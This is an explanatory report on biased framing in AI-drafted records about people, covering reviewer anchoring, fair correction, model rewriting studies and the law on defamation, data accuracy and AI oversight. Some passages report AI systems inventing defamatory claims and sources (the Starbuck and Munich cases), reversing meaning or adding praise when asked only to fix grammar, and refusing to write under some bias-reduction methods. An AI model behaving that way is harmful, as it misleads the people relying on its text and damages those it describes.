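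Other medical studies also show that professional review catches many factual errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Of the six physicians who edited the draft, all but the least experienced removed both. But these errors are false statements about what happened, so they are easier to recognise than biased framing made up of true statements.

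PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. The same design could be used to test whether reviewers notice bias, with drafts that hide who caused a harm or present one incident as a character trait.

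The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 39 social workers from 17 local authorities had widely varying views on how much oversight AI-written notes need. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

### Why reviewers miss biased wording

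People who start from a draft tend to keep much of it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of an AI draft kept about 86% of its words. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a good draft needs little editing. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports a more worrying result. Doctors in training edited summaries of hospital stays drafted by either physicians or a language model. Senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete, but also as containing more invented content, by about 1 point on a 10-point scale. Most of the inventions were minor.

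Anchoring is probably stronger for slanted wording than for invented facts. A reviewer who finds a made-up splint has a reason to delete it, but "supported the billing migration" doesn't look wrong, even if it understates the person's role.

Omissions are even harder to notice. *For the record* points out that a reviewer has to recognise what is missing from the text, while other errors are visible in it.

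Lack of time makes all of this worse. The doctors who edited the hospital summaries worked under time pressure, and participants in the hiring experiment had less than a minute for each résumé. Baumler and Daumé cite psychological research that found stereotypes work as shortcuts that make decisions quicker but less accurate and less fair. A hurried reviewer may therefore be less likely to check a stereotyped phrase and more likely to find it convincing.

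Reviewers may also share the stereotype. The storytellers' reluctance to accept a female detective fits this explanation. So does a study by Zipperling and colleagues, described by Baumler and Daumé, in which people whose own decisions were more gender-biased were more likely to rely on a biased AI system than on an unbiased one. But prejudice may not explain every case, because some people may simply trust the AI. Participants in the hiring experiment followed recommendations that went against racial stereotypes about as closely as those that matched them, and neither their stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices.

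Finally, a reviewer usually sees one case at a time, which can hide unequal treatment even from someone careful, unhurried and unprejudiced.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most promising remedy is to give reviewers a less biased draft. In the hiring experiment, people given even-handed recommendations chose even-handedly, and the students with the neutral assistant had the smallest gap. Hossain and colleagues also cite an earlier German experiment in which neither an assistant's suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias. This remedy has limits, though, because writers reject many of the suggestions. About 26% of American detectives are women, but Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for the finished stories to reach that share.

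Warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about some of them. Telling people that the AI could make mistakes reduced how much they adopted its bias. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning participants about the writing assistant, before or after they used it, made no difference.

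The task may explain the difference. Someone who distrusts the AI can look at the tissue sample again, but an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to check. Reviewing a summary falls in between. A warning might lead a reviewer to look up whether Ana led the migration, but it would help less in deciding how much space two complaints deserve.

In the hiring experiment, participants who first took an implicit association test chose applicants who went against the stereotype somewhat more often, for example Black applicants for high-status jobs. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, such as "White" with "high status". The university's press release describes the result as a 13% drop in bias, a figure that has been widely reported, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect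 that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. An employer could reasonably try such a test but shouldn't rely on it.

Reviewers can notice a bias and still act on it. Baumler and Daumé describe a study by Goyal and colleagues on loan decisions, in which explanations of an AI system's reasoning showed participants that it had taken gender into account. The explanations made participants more likely to notice the unfairness, but their own decisions became less fair. Telling them explicitly about the AI's biases reduced the problem.

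Another remedy is for reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the AI's, though this doesn't fully protect them from its influence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people decided whether 12 faces were mostly happy or mostly sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. The task was much simpler than judging a description of a person.

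A reviewer could do the equivalent by reading Ana's notes and writing down two or three main points before opening the draft. If the reviewer has already written "led the migration, supplier was late", the draft's "supported" and "struggling with deadlines" will stand out. Reading the source first should also help the reviewer notice omissions. The physicians at Davis knew what had happened in their appointments, and they reported omissions more often than any other fault. This is only indirect support, since Taylor and colleagues didn't compare them with reviewers who read the draft first.

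The case for a second reviewer also rests mainly on reasoning. Another person may catch what the first missed through haste or inexperience, as five of the six emergency physicians would have done for their colleague. The benefit will be smaller if both start from the same draft and hold the same stereotype. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they read the source before the draft and don't know the first reviewer's verdict. The two may still disagree about whether a change of emphasis was justified, as Park and colleagues did when they relabelled their disputed stories.

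## How can a passage be corrected fairly?

A reviewer's replacement for a faulty passage can also be unfair, and the safest place to find a fair one is the source record. Six kinds of repair cover most cases. The table applies them to the draft sentence about Ana, the finance employee whose review began with "Despite struggling with deadlines".

| Repair | When it fits | In Ana's draft |
|---|---|---|
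| Replace a judgement with the recorded fact | The record contains the event behind the judgement | "Abrasive style" becomes complaints about the tone of her emails |
| Restore the actor or cause | The record shows who acted, or why | "Supported" becomes "led", and the late supplier comes back |
| Restore the attribution | The claim is somebody's opinion or allegation | The criticism becomes a complaint again, not a fact about her |
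| Add an omitted fact | Its absence changes what readers think or do | She trained three new staff |
| Cut an identity detail | The reader has no use for it | Nothing to cut |
| Discard the draft and write from the record | The faults run through its whole structure | The best choice here |

A reviewer who patched the draft phrase by phrase might end up with this:

> Ana led the billing migration, which finished two weeks late because of a supplier, and trained three new staff. She received two complaints about the tone of her emails.

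Every fact in it matches the manager's notes. But the sentence still opens with the delay and closes with the complaints, and "despite" and "though" still set her work against her faults. It is quicker to put the draft aside and start from the notes:

> Ana led the billing migration, which finished two weeks late because a supplier was late. She trained three new staff. She received two complaints about the tone of her emails.

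The corrected passage keeps the delay because it is true and Ana's manager may already have heard about it. It gives the reason for the delay in the same sentence so that nobody reads one without the other. It drops "warm" because nothing in the notes supports it. If her manager finds her warm, he can add an example to the notes.

"Received two complaints" leaves open whether the emails were rude. If the notes identified the people who complained, "two customers complained" would be even better. The complaints come last, as in the notes, which gives them a little extra weight. A reviewer could reasonably end with the training instead. The new version is nine words longer than the draft. Corrections often add length, because describing what happened takes more words than calling someone "abrasive".

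Sometimes the record contains no facts that could replace a judgement. If the notes had not mentioned a late project, the reviewer would have to delete "struggling with deadlines" or ask the manager what it was based on.

### Corrections that add a new distortion

An edit meant to remove bias is an overcorrection if it cuts true and relevant information or adds undeserved praise. Kind reviewers are probably more prone to this than careless ones.

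A blunt sentence can be fair, and softening it can harm the person it describes. Suppose a care note reads "Mr Okafor cannot feed himself." If a reviewer finds this harsh and writes instead that he "enjoys company at mealtimes", the ward might send him a tray but no carer to help him eat.

Replacing a stigmatising word with one from an approved list can introduce a diagnosis that the record doesn't support. *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, a press release from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, lists alternatives such as "person with substance use disorder" for "addict" and "alcohol use disorder" for "habit". These are good defaults for a patient with that diagnosis. But if a note mentions only a man's drinking habit, the approved term gives him a diagnosis that no doctor has made. If the record contains the detail, "He drinks four pints most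 evenings" avoids both the label and the diagnosis.

False balance presents two sides as equally supported when the evidence favors one. Suppose a file contains camera footage of a security guard pushing a man, along with the guard's admission that he did it. A reviewer who writes "accounts of the incident differ" to be fair to both men introduces a dispute that isn't in the file.

Adding praise to offset criticism is a related mistake. Calling Ana "a valued member of the team" would soften the complaints, but the notes don't support it, and a colleague whose review lacked the phrase would look worse by comparison. The phrase might also keep Ana from realizing that she needs to change how she writes emails.

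Deleting an identity detail can do more damage than leaving in a needless one. If a reviewer removes "deaf" from a referral letter, the clinic may try to book the appointment by phone. A man's complaint of racist abuse no longer makes sense if a reviewer removes his race.

Software can overcorrect by writing almost nothing. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in a model's open-ended writing. Six of them cut the average harm score from 0.96 (out of a possible 6) to 0.24 or less, mostly because the model refused to write. The refusal score rose from 0.10 to at least 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the text became much less specific. Training alone left refusals unchanged and the text nearly as specific, but lowered the harm score only to 0.76.

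### Person-first and identity-first wording

Some corrections depend on what people want to be called. For example, someone may prefer person-first wording ("person with autism") or identity-first wording ("autistic person").

Disability activists campaigned in the 1980s for person-first wording, such as "person with a disability", according to *Who you are or what you have*, a history of person-first and identity-first wording. They argued that "disabled person" and "paraplegic" reduced people to their disability. The American Psychological Association recommended person-first wording until 2020. After a backlash led by disability scholars and psychologists, it changed its advice that year, telling writers to use whatever wording suits the context, including the preference of the people concerned.

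Critics of person-first language have a grammatical argument as well as a political one. Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022) explain in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?* that English usually puts welcome qualities before the noun. We write "beautiful people", not "people with beauty", so putting a condition after the noun may mark it as something bad. In line with this, *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* cites a finding that writers use person-first phrases more often for children with disabilities than for children without them. Many autistic people also regard autism as part of who they are, although some who prefer "person with autism" do too.

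Surveys of autistic people have found different wording preferences in different countries. *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community* reports that 87% of autistic respondents in an American survey chose identity-first wording when they had to pick one form. In a British survey that allowed several answers, it reports, 61% endorsed "autistic", 45% "on the autism spectrum" and 28% "person with autism". *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, a survey of 654 English-speaking autistic adults in several countries, also found "autistic person" among the most popular terms. But when Buijsman and colleagues surveyed 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands, 68.3% preferred person-first wording and 22.7% identity-first.

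Dutch culture, the use of the Dutch noun *autist* as an insult, and how respondents were recruited may each explain some of the difference. Some respondents to two of the English-language surveys came through social media, which may have attracted activists, while the Dutch respondents belonged to a research register that many had joined years earlier. The English-language figures may therefore overstate support for "autistic person", though probably not by enough to reverse the result.

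Relatives and professionals are a poor guide to what someone prefers. Dutch parents of autistic children favoured person-first wording (82.5%) even more strongly than autistic adults did. In Britain, professionals tended to prefer "person with autism", while autistic people tended to prefer "autistic person".

It is less clear that the choice between person-first and identity-first wording affects readers. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, showed one form or the other to 238 people aged 18 to 30, of whom 16% were disabled. The wording made no difference to how central they thought the disability was to the person's identity. The participants preferred person-first wording for most disabilities but identity-first for sensory ones, as in "blind person". Noun labels may matter more than word order. In an experiment described in *Changing Language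 May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions*, students thought a mental illness was more permanent when they read a noun label, such as "is a schizophrenic", than when they read an adjective or a phrase with "has".

These disagreements support the BBC's advice to ask the person which term they use. If that isn't possible and the record doesn't show it, the term that people with that condition usually prefer in that language is a reasonable fallback. A reviewer who changes "I'm autistic" to "she has autism" to follow a style guide overrides the person's own choice of term.

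### Asking a model to make the correction

A busy reviewer may ask a language model to rewrite a passage. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models from 2024 and earlier could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They used sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten between 2004 and 2019 because the wording was biased.

The models were bad at telling the biased sentences from the corrected ones. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences as biased and Mistral-Medium too few. The models relied heavily on conspicuous words. For example, GPT-4 flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, because it treated the advertisement's claim as the writer's own.

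GPT-4 did better at rewriting 200 sentences already known to be biased. On average, it removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were also removed by the editors. Excluding common words such as "the", it changed about 14 words per sentence, while the editors changed about 4. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. In one case, an editor fixed a sentence by deleting "unfortunately", and GPT-4 made that change along with many others.

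Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped a little. With the simpler of two prompts, 47% of its removals matched the editors', up from 37%, but it made only 67% of the removals the editors had made, down from 77%.

The researchers treated the editors' versions as correct, but they weren't always. One article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and an editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain. One of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

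The researchers showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites without revealing who had written them. The readers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They weren't Wikipedia editors, and GPT-4's improvements to grammar and style may have influenced them. A reviewer comparing two corrected versions of a reference could likewise choose the smoother one even if the other is closer to the record.

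The detection score is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. But newer models still tend to change too much. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised the essays without AI. The models' revisions differed much more from the originals than the students' own did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

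One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. A similar error in a personnel file could turn a commendation into a warning.

The models also made the essays more emotional. Positive words became 37% to 54% more frequent and negative words 24% to 38% more frequent, while the students' own revisions typically changed either by less than 5%. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, warns that a preference for positive wording could turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. A model asked to make a criticism fairer may therefore add unearned praise.

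Abdulhai and colleagues also found a sign of false balance. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people writing without AI. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have used it more.

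### Writing that starts to sound alike

Rewriting can make people's writing more uniform even when it keeps the meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished texts that people had written. This cut the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. It also made software that guessed authors' personal characteristics from their writing six percentage points less accurate on average, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study.

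Those models are old, and the study concerned the people who write texts rather than the people described in them. Still, the study gives a reason to leave some passages alone. A client's own statement in a case file, or a referee's odd but telling remark, may lose much of its value once a model has rewritten it to sound like everyone else's.

Sourati and colleagues also report that the rewrites largely kept the original meaning, which seems to contradict the findings on student essays. Differences in the models, the instructions, and the way meaning was measured may each explain part of this. They used software to score similarity of meaning, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Such scores are good at showing that two texts cover the same subject, but much less reliable for detecting a single changed word. For example, "Ana led the migration" and "Ana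 supported the migration" would probably score as very similar.

### Why a rewrite needs a second check

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found general measures of similarity too crude for this purpose. The researchers built a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe would lower the score a lot, while reordering the ingredients would not lower it. The general measures, including a model acting as judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these programs' scores.

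Laban and colleagues gave 19 models real documents to edit. After each edit, they asked the model to reverse it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The errors were few but serious, and nothing in the documents drew attention to them. After one edit and its reversal, the same three models scored between 94% and 97%.

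Those tasks, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files, were harder than rewording a paragraph, and newer models may do better. But a reviewer who asks for repeated revisions takes the same kind of risk, and can reduce it by going back to the record each time instead of polishing the latest version.

Tools for removing bias can introduce errors. UnBias-Plus, a free program from Canada's Vector Institute, highlights biased phrases, explains what is wrong with them and suggests replacements. In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) tested the program's two models on 350 news passages, half of them biased. According to an AI judge's scores, the models removed 58% to 61% of the bias, but one fabricated content at a rate of 3.6% and the other at 5.3%. The researchers describe the program as an assistant for reviewers, not a final authority on fairness.

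The second check should cover the whole passage, because a model may have changed sentences that had nothing wrong with them. Software that marks every difference between two versions makes this quicker, though it can't show what both versions omit. Checking is also easier when an editor can accept or reject each change separately. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that models tend to make scattered changes that depend on one another, which prevents this. They trained a small Llama model to suggest independent edits that preserve the meaning. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate in tone as those another system had completely rewritten. They worked on rude or confused arguments, but the same design would suit a reviewer who wants to restore "led"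 and leave everything else alone.

### Repairing the cause

Correcting Ana's review doesn't prevent the same fault in the next employee's review. If the fault keeps appearing, the cause may be the prompt, the template, the model or the notes.

Unfair framing that comes from a template is easy to overlook. A form that asks for one strength and one weakness produces false balance for everyone, and a box headed "Personality" encourages the use of words like "warm" and "abrasive". Changing the headings to "Work completed" and "Problems and their causes" would take little effort.

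Adding specific instructions to the prompt can help. The clearest success comes from a study of alcohol and drug questions by Wang and colleagues. Doctors checked 14 models' answers to 60 prompts and found stigmatising language in 35.4% of the answers. The prompts were then revised to include official guidance on which terms to avoid, according to Sethi and colleagues. The figure fell to 6.3%, which still leaves about one answer in 16 for a reviewer to catch.

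General instructions to be fair had inconsistent results for stories, reviews and essays, and they have done no better in other tests. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) added "Avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive" to prompts for invented characters and found no significant improvement on any kind of bias it measured. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several ways to reduce bias through prompts, and none worked consistently across models.

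Even a precise instruction can fail when it concerns a judgement. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise informal language when marking students' work, and both penalised it anyway. A model can check its own text for the word "addict" fairly easily, but it may not be able to set aside an association that affects how it reads the work. If so, a company would do better to ask for things a reader can see in the text, such as the verb used in the notes, the reason for any delay and the source of every complaint. These instructions are only a suggestion, and the company should run a paired audit before relying on them.

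Instructions against bias can work in a simple test and fail in use, so it is important to audit them on realistic material. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants and warned against bias in every prompt. In a simple test, the models treated groups almost equally. When the researchers added ordinary details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The study tested decisions rather than written descriptions, but prompts for references and reviews contain the same kind of detail.

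Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal activity. They compared a model's activity as it processed text about different groups, and found one pattern that tracked race and another that tracked gender. They then held each pattern at a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

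Developers can also retrain a model, as in the work on political consistency. But a repair aimed at one bias can make another worse, according to the full title of *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025). So a company whose supplier has fixed a gap between men and women should also repeat its audits for age, race and disability.

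## What does the law say about unfair descriptions?

Courts act on false statements of fact far more readily than on slanted wording. Every statement in the slanted summary of Joan Hewitt's file is true, so in most countries she would find it hard to sue for defamation. She might do better under data protection or discrimination law, which apply different tests.

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement about someone, made to at least one other person, that damages their reputation. A reference read by one hiring manager can be enough. The statement normally has to be one of fact, meaning that evidence could prove it true or false. "Ana missed the deadline" is a statement of fact, while "Ana is hard to work with" is an opinion.

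Adding "in my opinion" to a statement doesn't necessarily protect the writer from a defamation suit. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court explained that a speaker who says "in my opinion" someone is a liar implies that he knows facts to support it. If those facts are false, the person called a liar may be able to sue. But much of the wording that harms people in reviews and case notes, such as "abrasive" or "does not engage", is vague enough for a court to treat it as opinion.

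### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over what its AI tools had written about him. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. The opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists 22 statements that Starbuck says the tools produced between August and October 2025. According to these statements, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he once shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools invented all of this, along with the sources they cited. Google does not contend that any of it is true.

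Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements. In response, Starbuck mainly cited the chatbot's own output, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its figure. Google's point is fair because chatbots often make up facts about themselves, but at this stage a Delaware court considers only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Adams accepted that the figure might be right and noted that Starbuck may find it hard to prove later.

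The other main dispute was about what Google knew. Under American law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Starbuck had complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023. He also sent letters that reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that these complaints could support a finding of malice, although the court has not yet been shown what the letters said.

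Google also relied on its warnings that AI output may be wrong. A similar defence helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in May 2025, but that court had evidence of which warnings the user saw. Adams had no such evidence, so she put off deciding whether the warnings protected Google.

The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. No court has decided whether Google defamed Starbuck, and there seems to be no later ruling. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that Google could be liable for Bard's older statements, including one linking him to a white supremacist. But the judge treats those statements only as background, and Starbuck is not suing over them.

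### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has gone further and held Google liable. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to a Munich publisher's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The software had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and one of its cited sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

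The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction banning most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

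Search engines in Germany usually have to act on other people's content only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because the Overview was Google's own statement. It had its own structure and wording, gave readers advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement is not excused because readers can check it, and that an Overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

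The court's treatment of opinion matters more for slanted wording. It classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion because fact and judgement were inseparable. German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions, but the court ruled against this one, mainly because it rested on a false connection to other companies. The court also gave the opinion less weight because it came from an algorithm and so expressed no person's conviction. If other courts agree, "abrasive" could have less protection when a model supplies it than when a manager writes it. A manager who reads the word and signs the review might restore that protection by adopting the opinion, but the court did not consider such a case.

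The publishers lost on two points. The Overview had linked them to a debt collection company. The court did not think this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. They also wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The Overviews had not said this, and the court refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw.

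Google said it would appeal the ruling and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision seems to have appeared yet.

Other German courts have reached similar results under different laws. LG Hamburg (2025) banned a chatbot's false claim, posted on X, that an association received state funding. In May 2026, an appeal court in Hamm ruled for a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, against a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot had credited its directors with specialist qualifications they lacked. The court rejected the company's argument that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). That case concerned unfair competition, and it shows that a flattering error can be unlawful too. It may still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In *Who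 Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Oxford Faculty of Law blog, 2026), Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging.

Google won a trade mark case in Berlin on 1 June 2026 over AI texts that named cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. The texts stayed close to the search results and included a supporting link for each statement. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the two rulings and concludes that a provider runs more risk the further its text moves from its sources.

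### True statements that create a false impression

A writer can sometimes defame a person without stating anything false. The standard American example is *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978). A newspaper reported that a woman had shot Mrs Nichols after finding her husband with Mrs Nichols at the Nichols home. Readers would naturally suspect an affair, but the newspaper had left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also there, and that everyone was sitting in the living room talking. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that literally true statements were no defence if the report as a whole conveyed something false.

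German courts accept legal claims over implied statements, within limits. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) explained that an implied statement is unlawful only if it is a statement of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Otherwise, writers would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion a reader might reach.

In October 2022, a satirical programme on the German channel ZDF linked the head of the country's cybersecurity agency to Russian intelligence circles through an association he had co-founded. He had left the association in 2016, and the company with Russian ties that the link relied on joined it in 2020. He complained that the programme never told viewers this. The presenter asked sarcastic questions about whether the man had knowingly been in contact with Russian intelligence, but did not say outright that he had. The interior minister removed him from his duties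 eleven days after the broadcast, and her ministry eventually said that the allegations were unfounded.

The first court read the questions as a factual claim and banned them. An appeal court upheld the ban on 16 June 2026. According to a headnote to OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (2026), a programme that presents facts to lead viewers to a conclusion must not withhold essential facts that could give the matter a different weight. The man received no compensation, partly because he had not pursued his claim urgently enough.

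British law is stricter about employment references. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care over a reference. The Court of Appeal added in *Bartholomew v Hackney* (1999) that a reference must not mislead overall, even if each part is accurate. Bartholomew lost because his former employer had fairly mentioned disciplinary proceedings that were unfinished when he left. A reference for Ana that mentioned the late project but left out the supplier would be easier to challenge.

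### Accuracy and correction under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that keep records about people, and the UK has a similar law. The GDPR protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it. People do not have to prove damage to their reputation to have a record corrected under it.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose it serves. A person can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate data, and normally has a right to a reply within a month. People can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own. This is one of the few legal rules that deal directly with omission. If Ana's review said she "supported" the migration, she could ask the company to change it to "led". If it mentioned the delay but not the supplier that caused it, she could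 ask the company to add the cause.

The law is harder to apply to opinions than to facts. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. By the same reasoning, a model's inference that someone is unreliable is personal data about them. But the court said that a candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam, because the answers accurately record what the candidate knew that day.

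An opinion can likewise be an accurate record of what somebody thought. The UK's data protection regulator advises organisations to label opinions as opinions and, where appropriate, to make clear whose they are. British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so Ana could challenge "struggling with deadlines" if it rests on a delay she did not cause. She would have less chance of getting "abrasive" removed, though she could ask for a note that she disagrees.

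The GDPR also limits personal data to what is relevant and necessary, and gives health data extra protection. Joan Hewitt's best argument would be that her medication is not relevant to an annual review.

Regulators have applied the accuracy rule to chatbots. In 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, examined ChatGPT and concluded that warning users about errors is helpful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. In March 2025, the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as the murderer of two of his children. The same answer included correct details about his family and home town. Like the court cases, the complaint concerned a plain falsehood, so it gives little guidance on slanted wording.

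### When wording becomes evidence of discrimination

Biased wording is rarely unlawful discrimination by itself, although degrading language can be harassment. A claimant usually has to show worse treatment in an area the law covers, such as work, credit or public services. The wording then helps to explain why the claimant was treated worse.

The classic case on unfair descriptions is *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). An accounting firm put off making Ann Hopkins a partner despite her strong record. One partner had called her "macho" in writing, and another advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The US Supreme Court treated such remarks as evidence that her sex had played a part in the decision. It also warned that stereotyped remarks do not automatically prove discrimination, because the claimant must connect them to what the employer did.

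If a loan note calls a baker "a Muslim mother of three" and the lender refuses her the loan, she could point to the note as a sign that her religion or sex counted against her. In the EU, once a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate.

A paired audit could supply some of those facts. Discrimination claims often depend on whether someone in a comparable situation was treated better, and a swap test creates that comparison artificially. But a claimant needs to show what happened to her, and an audit only shows how software behaves on average. Rickman's results, for example, would not be enough to prove the claim of a woman who believed she had lost care because of a summary.

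An organisation may also break the law without deliberately treating anyone differently. In the EU and the UK, a practice that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. American employment law has a similar rule, known as disparate impact. A 2025 executive order made such cases a low priority for federal agencies, but workers can still bring them.

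### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that screen job applicants, evaluate workers, assess people's creditworthiness, or help public authorities decide who receives benefits and services. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

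It is less clear whether a tool that only summarises notes is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence a decision. A company might claim this exemption for software that tidies a manager's notes, but the claim would be weaker for a care summary that a manager reads instead of the file. A system on the high-risk list can't use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning it automatically uses their data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability.

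The Act's bans on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. On that timetable, the oversight duties are not yet binding in December 2026.

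The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An organisation therefore can't escape the rule just by having an employee sign the result. Relying on a signature would also be unwise, because people in the hiring experiment closely followed biased recommendations.

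### What this means for a reviewer

| Problem in the text | Law that may help the person | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Defamation, data accuracy | In the US, public figures must prove actual malice |
| A harsh judgement | Defamation, if it rests on or implies false facts | Most opinions have legal protection |
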